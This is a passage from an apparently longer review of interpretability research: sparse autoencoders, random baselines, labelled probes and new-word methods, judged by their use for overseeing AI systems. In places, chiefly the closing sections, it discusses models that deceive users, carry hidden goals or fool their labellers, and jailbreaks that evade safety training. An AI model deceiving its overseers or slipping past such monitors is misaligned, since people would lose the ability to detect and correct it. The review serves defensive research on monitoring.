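Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a theory of why some features recur. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features drawn from a fixed set. Number these from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which feature i is active. Under certain conditions, a well-trained autoencoder with m features will recover every atomic feature that satisfies

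pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …)

where C is a constant. The sum covers all the atomic features beyond the m most common ones. As the dictionary grows, this sum shrinks and rarer features pass the threshold. One of the conditions is that no two features always occur together, though a version of the result also covers hierarchies in which a specific feature always comes with a general one.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had a match in every larger one. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data.

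These results are good evidence that sparse autoencoders converge on many common features. The threshold is a concern for oversight because a concept such as deliberate deception may be rare in the training data. It might fall below the threshold even in a large dictionary unless researchers add examples.

### Whether features are basic units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would produce a complete list of a model's basic concepts. In the first of two tests of this idea, Leask and colleagues took features from a GPT-2 autoencoder with 1,536 features and added them to one with 768. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed something. For instance, it had no counterpart to the larger one's feature for "make sure".

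They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from a larger dictionary, to see whether those features had simpler parts. It used about four parts per feature and explained 55% of the variation in the directions. The feature for Albert Einstein combined parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

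Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. The features can still resemble human concepts, since people also think of Einstein as one person with several properties. The finding mainly counts against the hope of compiling a definitive list of features that could show that a dangerous concept is absent.

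Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They used three hierarchies with known answers (places, species, and the opening letters of words) and checked whether autoencoders found both the broad and the narrow categories. Average accuracy at every level was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. A feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate as medium-sized dictionaries split it into features such as "ab" and "ap", but its accuracy recovered in larger ones. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more features per input. Some of the instability found in earlier studies may therefore come from the settings those studies used.

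### Random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders against known features and against random baselines. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all the most common ones.

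They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the weights at or near random values. These restricted versions scored nearly as well as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a feature's automatic description predicts when it is active, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one attribute of something without affecting others. Such scores are therefore weak evidence that ordinary features are meaningful, though the result doesn't show that they are meaningless, since the remaining weights could still adapt to the model.

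*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, often got description scores similar to those for trained models. Some of the features these autoencoders found may simply follow the words in the input.

### Comparisons with labelled probes

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a passage and for steering a model to write about it. They used two Gemma 2 models and took 500 concepts per test from the names of the autoencoders' own features. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages containing each concept. The methods that needed labelled data learned from 144 examples per concept.

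The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and requires the response to be fluent, relevant and about the concept.

| Method | Labelled examples? | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
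| Prompting a language model | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labels | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | Yes | 0.914 | |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by name | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The two autoencoder rows suggest why features looked so poor. For most concepts, the dictionary contained a feature that detected the concept well, but searching by the concept's name often turned up a different one. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic naming. As with syntax, labelled examples made it much easier to find what was already there. But word counts detected the concepts just as well, so many of them were easy to recognise from vocabulary alone.

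A partial rebuttal also depends on labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) named features by matching them with the tags that users give their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, then steered Gemma 2 9B with at most the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums this worked about as well as a common fine-tuning method had in Wu and colleagues' tests, although prompting still worked better. Some autoencoder features evidently do influence a model as their names suggest, if people have good labels to select them with.

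Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether autoencoders add anything to ordinary probes for detection. For each of 113 classification tasks, such as recognising a front-page headline, they used validation data to choose the best method, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Including autoencoder probes slightly lowered average accuracy under normal conditions. It also did not help on average when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, which is where a dictionary of meaningful concepts should have been most useful.

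In the test closest to real oversight, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried in 2025 to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They trained probes on about 4,000 requests, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training), then tested them on other datasets and on jailbreaks absent from the training data. A linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on the new cases. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training cases. A probe on about 20 features fit the training cases but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap between the two probes.

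Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed the model's concept of harmful intent or whether the model had no single such concept. A linear probe could succeed either way, because it can combine many weaker signals. The autoencoder's features were still useful for revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless requests, such as final brackets, which a probe could have learned instead of harm. Smith and colleagues corrected these differences before the comparison, and this correction may have helped the linear probe too.

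The team then lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's wider move from reverse-engineering whole networks to methods it can test on concrete tasks.

### Where the parallel may fail

Most grammar inducers were tiny compared with modern language models, so their failures may be weak evidence about what a capable network learns. A parse score of 65 is therefore a poor estimate of how many concepts a large model shares with us. Size is less of a problem for the results on sparse autoencoders, which concern features of language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In Paulo and Belrose's study, the largest model had the least overlap between seeds, though its dictionary was also larger. None of these tests used a frontier model, and models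 of that size might group things more as people do, or less.

People also name everyday concepts when they write, but they seldom mark phrases. They write "he lied" far more often than "this is a noun phrase", so a language model has direct evidence of how we use the word "lie". This probably makes everyday concepts easier to learn and to find by prompting. But an overseer needs to detect when the model itself is misleading someone, and ordinary text describes other people's lies without labeling the model's own. A feature for stories about deception could be active in an honest summary of *Othello* and inactive while the model deceives its user.

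The treebank's conventions explain part of the mismatch, because syntax is partly a construct of theorists. A network could disagree with linguists and still think about the world much as ordinary people do. However, untrained people in Liu and colleagues' deletion task recognised many of the same units as linguists, so the mismatch isn't only with theorists. Safety concepts also need conventions. People can disagree about whether a misleading omission counts as deception, and they would need guidelines to label such cases consistently. The human standard may be less reliable for deception than for syntax.

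The best reason to doubt the parallel is that oversight may need only a few concepts. A parser has to get every phrase right, but an operator may only want to detect harmful intent, which Smith and colleagues' linear probe did very well. That result supports labelled probes more than unsupervised discovery. An operator who relies on a short list of concepts also has to know in advance which ones to include. Sparse autoencoders are attractive largely because they might reveal a danger nobody thought to label, but the evidence for that use is weaker.

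### Learning words for the model's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose that people learn the model's concepts instead of looking only for their own. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently and need new words to communicate. Hewitt had earlier helped create the structural probe.

Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays far better than any person, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters could learn these concepts even though they had no established human name. Hewitt and colleagues also think new words protect against confirmation bias. When researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it a "sentiment neuron". A new word would have been a reminder that the network's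 concept may differ from ours in ways nobody has examined.

Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words. One word controlled the length of responses, another made them more varied, and a third stood for the model's own concept of a good response. People can use these words in ordinary prompts and combine them with other instructions.

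Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as models improve, because a system that surpasses people will probably use concepts that people lack. Someone who holds the convergence view could reply that the gap will close by itself. Hewitt and colleagues also point to small changes in a prompt that drastically alter a model's answer for no reason a person can see. These examples show that present models differ from people, but not how much of the difference will last.

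A new word is useful for oversight only if people can find out what it means. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) tries asking the model. One new word came from training a model to give wrong answers, and when asked about the word, the model described incorrect answers. Not every question produced a useful description. A model's account of its own concept could also be incomplete or false, so researchers would need to check it against the model's behaviour. New words therefore change the translation problem but do not remove it. They may be most useful where people have no suitable concept, as with some of AlphaZero's ideas.

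### Practical lessons

Anyone who reports that a network has a human concept should compare the result with a trivial baseline, such as the right-branching rule for parsers or random directions for autoencoders. For a deception detector, the baselines should include a classifier that uses only the words of the conversation, since counting words worked well in AxBench.

An average over many concepts can hide an important failure, as it did with verb phrases in Klein and Manning's model and rare features in Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders. A report on a deception detector should therefore give the results for deception separately, including how many deceptions the detector misses at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

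Training a model several times with different seeds is an easy way to find features that depend on chance. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that recur are more likely to matter to the model. But a recurring feature may still not match how people group things, as RL-SPINN's left-branching trees show.

Some labelled cases are worth having even for a method that doesn't need them. Shi and colleagues' supervised parser needed only a few dozen to outperform the unsupervised ones, and in AxBench, choosing features with labelled cases gave much better features than choosing them by name. Researchers should set aside some labelled cases for the final test, ideally of a different kind from the training cases, as Smith and colleagues did with new jailbreaks.

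Testing whether the model uses the feature is also important. In AxBench, linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Timkey and Linzen found a similar gap in GPT-2's attention heads. Intervening on the feature should change behaviour in the way the feature's label would lead us to expect, and do so more than intervening on a random feature. A warning system needs only a reliable signal, so it can work even if the feature fails this test. But if the model doesn't rely on the signal, we have less reason to expect the signal to stay reliable when the model or its situation changes.

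These lessons are harder to apply to deception than to syntax, because overseers often have no equivalent of a treebank to check against. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and label the results, but a model that follows such an instruction may be in a different internal state from one that deceives on its own initiative. They can also train a model to have a hidden goal, so that they know the correct answer, just as they know the structure of an artificial language used to test grammar induction. Success in such cases is encouraging but may not carry over to deception that nobody set up. Getting enough labels may be less of a problem than getting them for the cases that matter most, in which, as with the stolen diamond, the model has fooled the people who would do the labelling.
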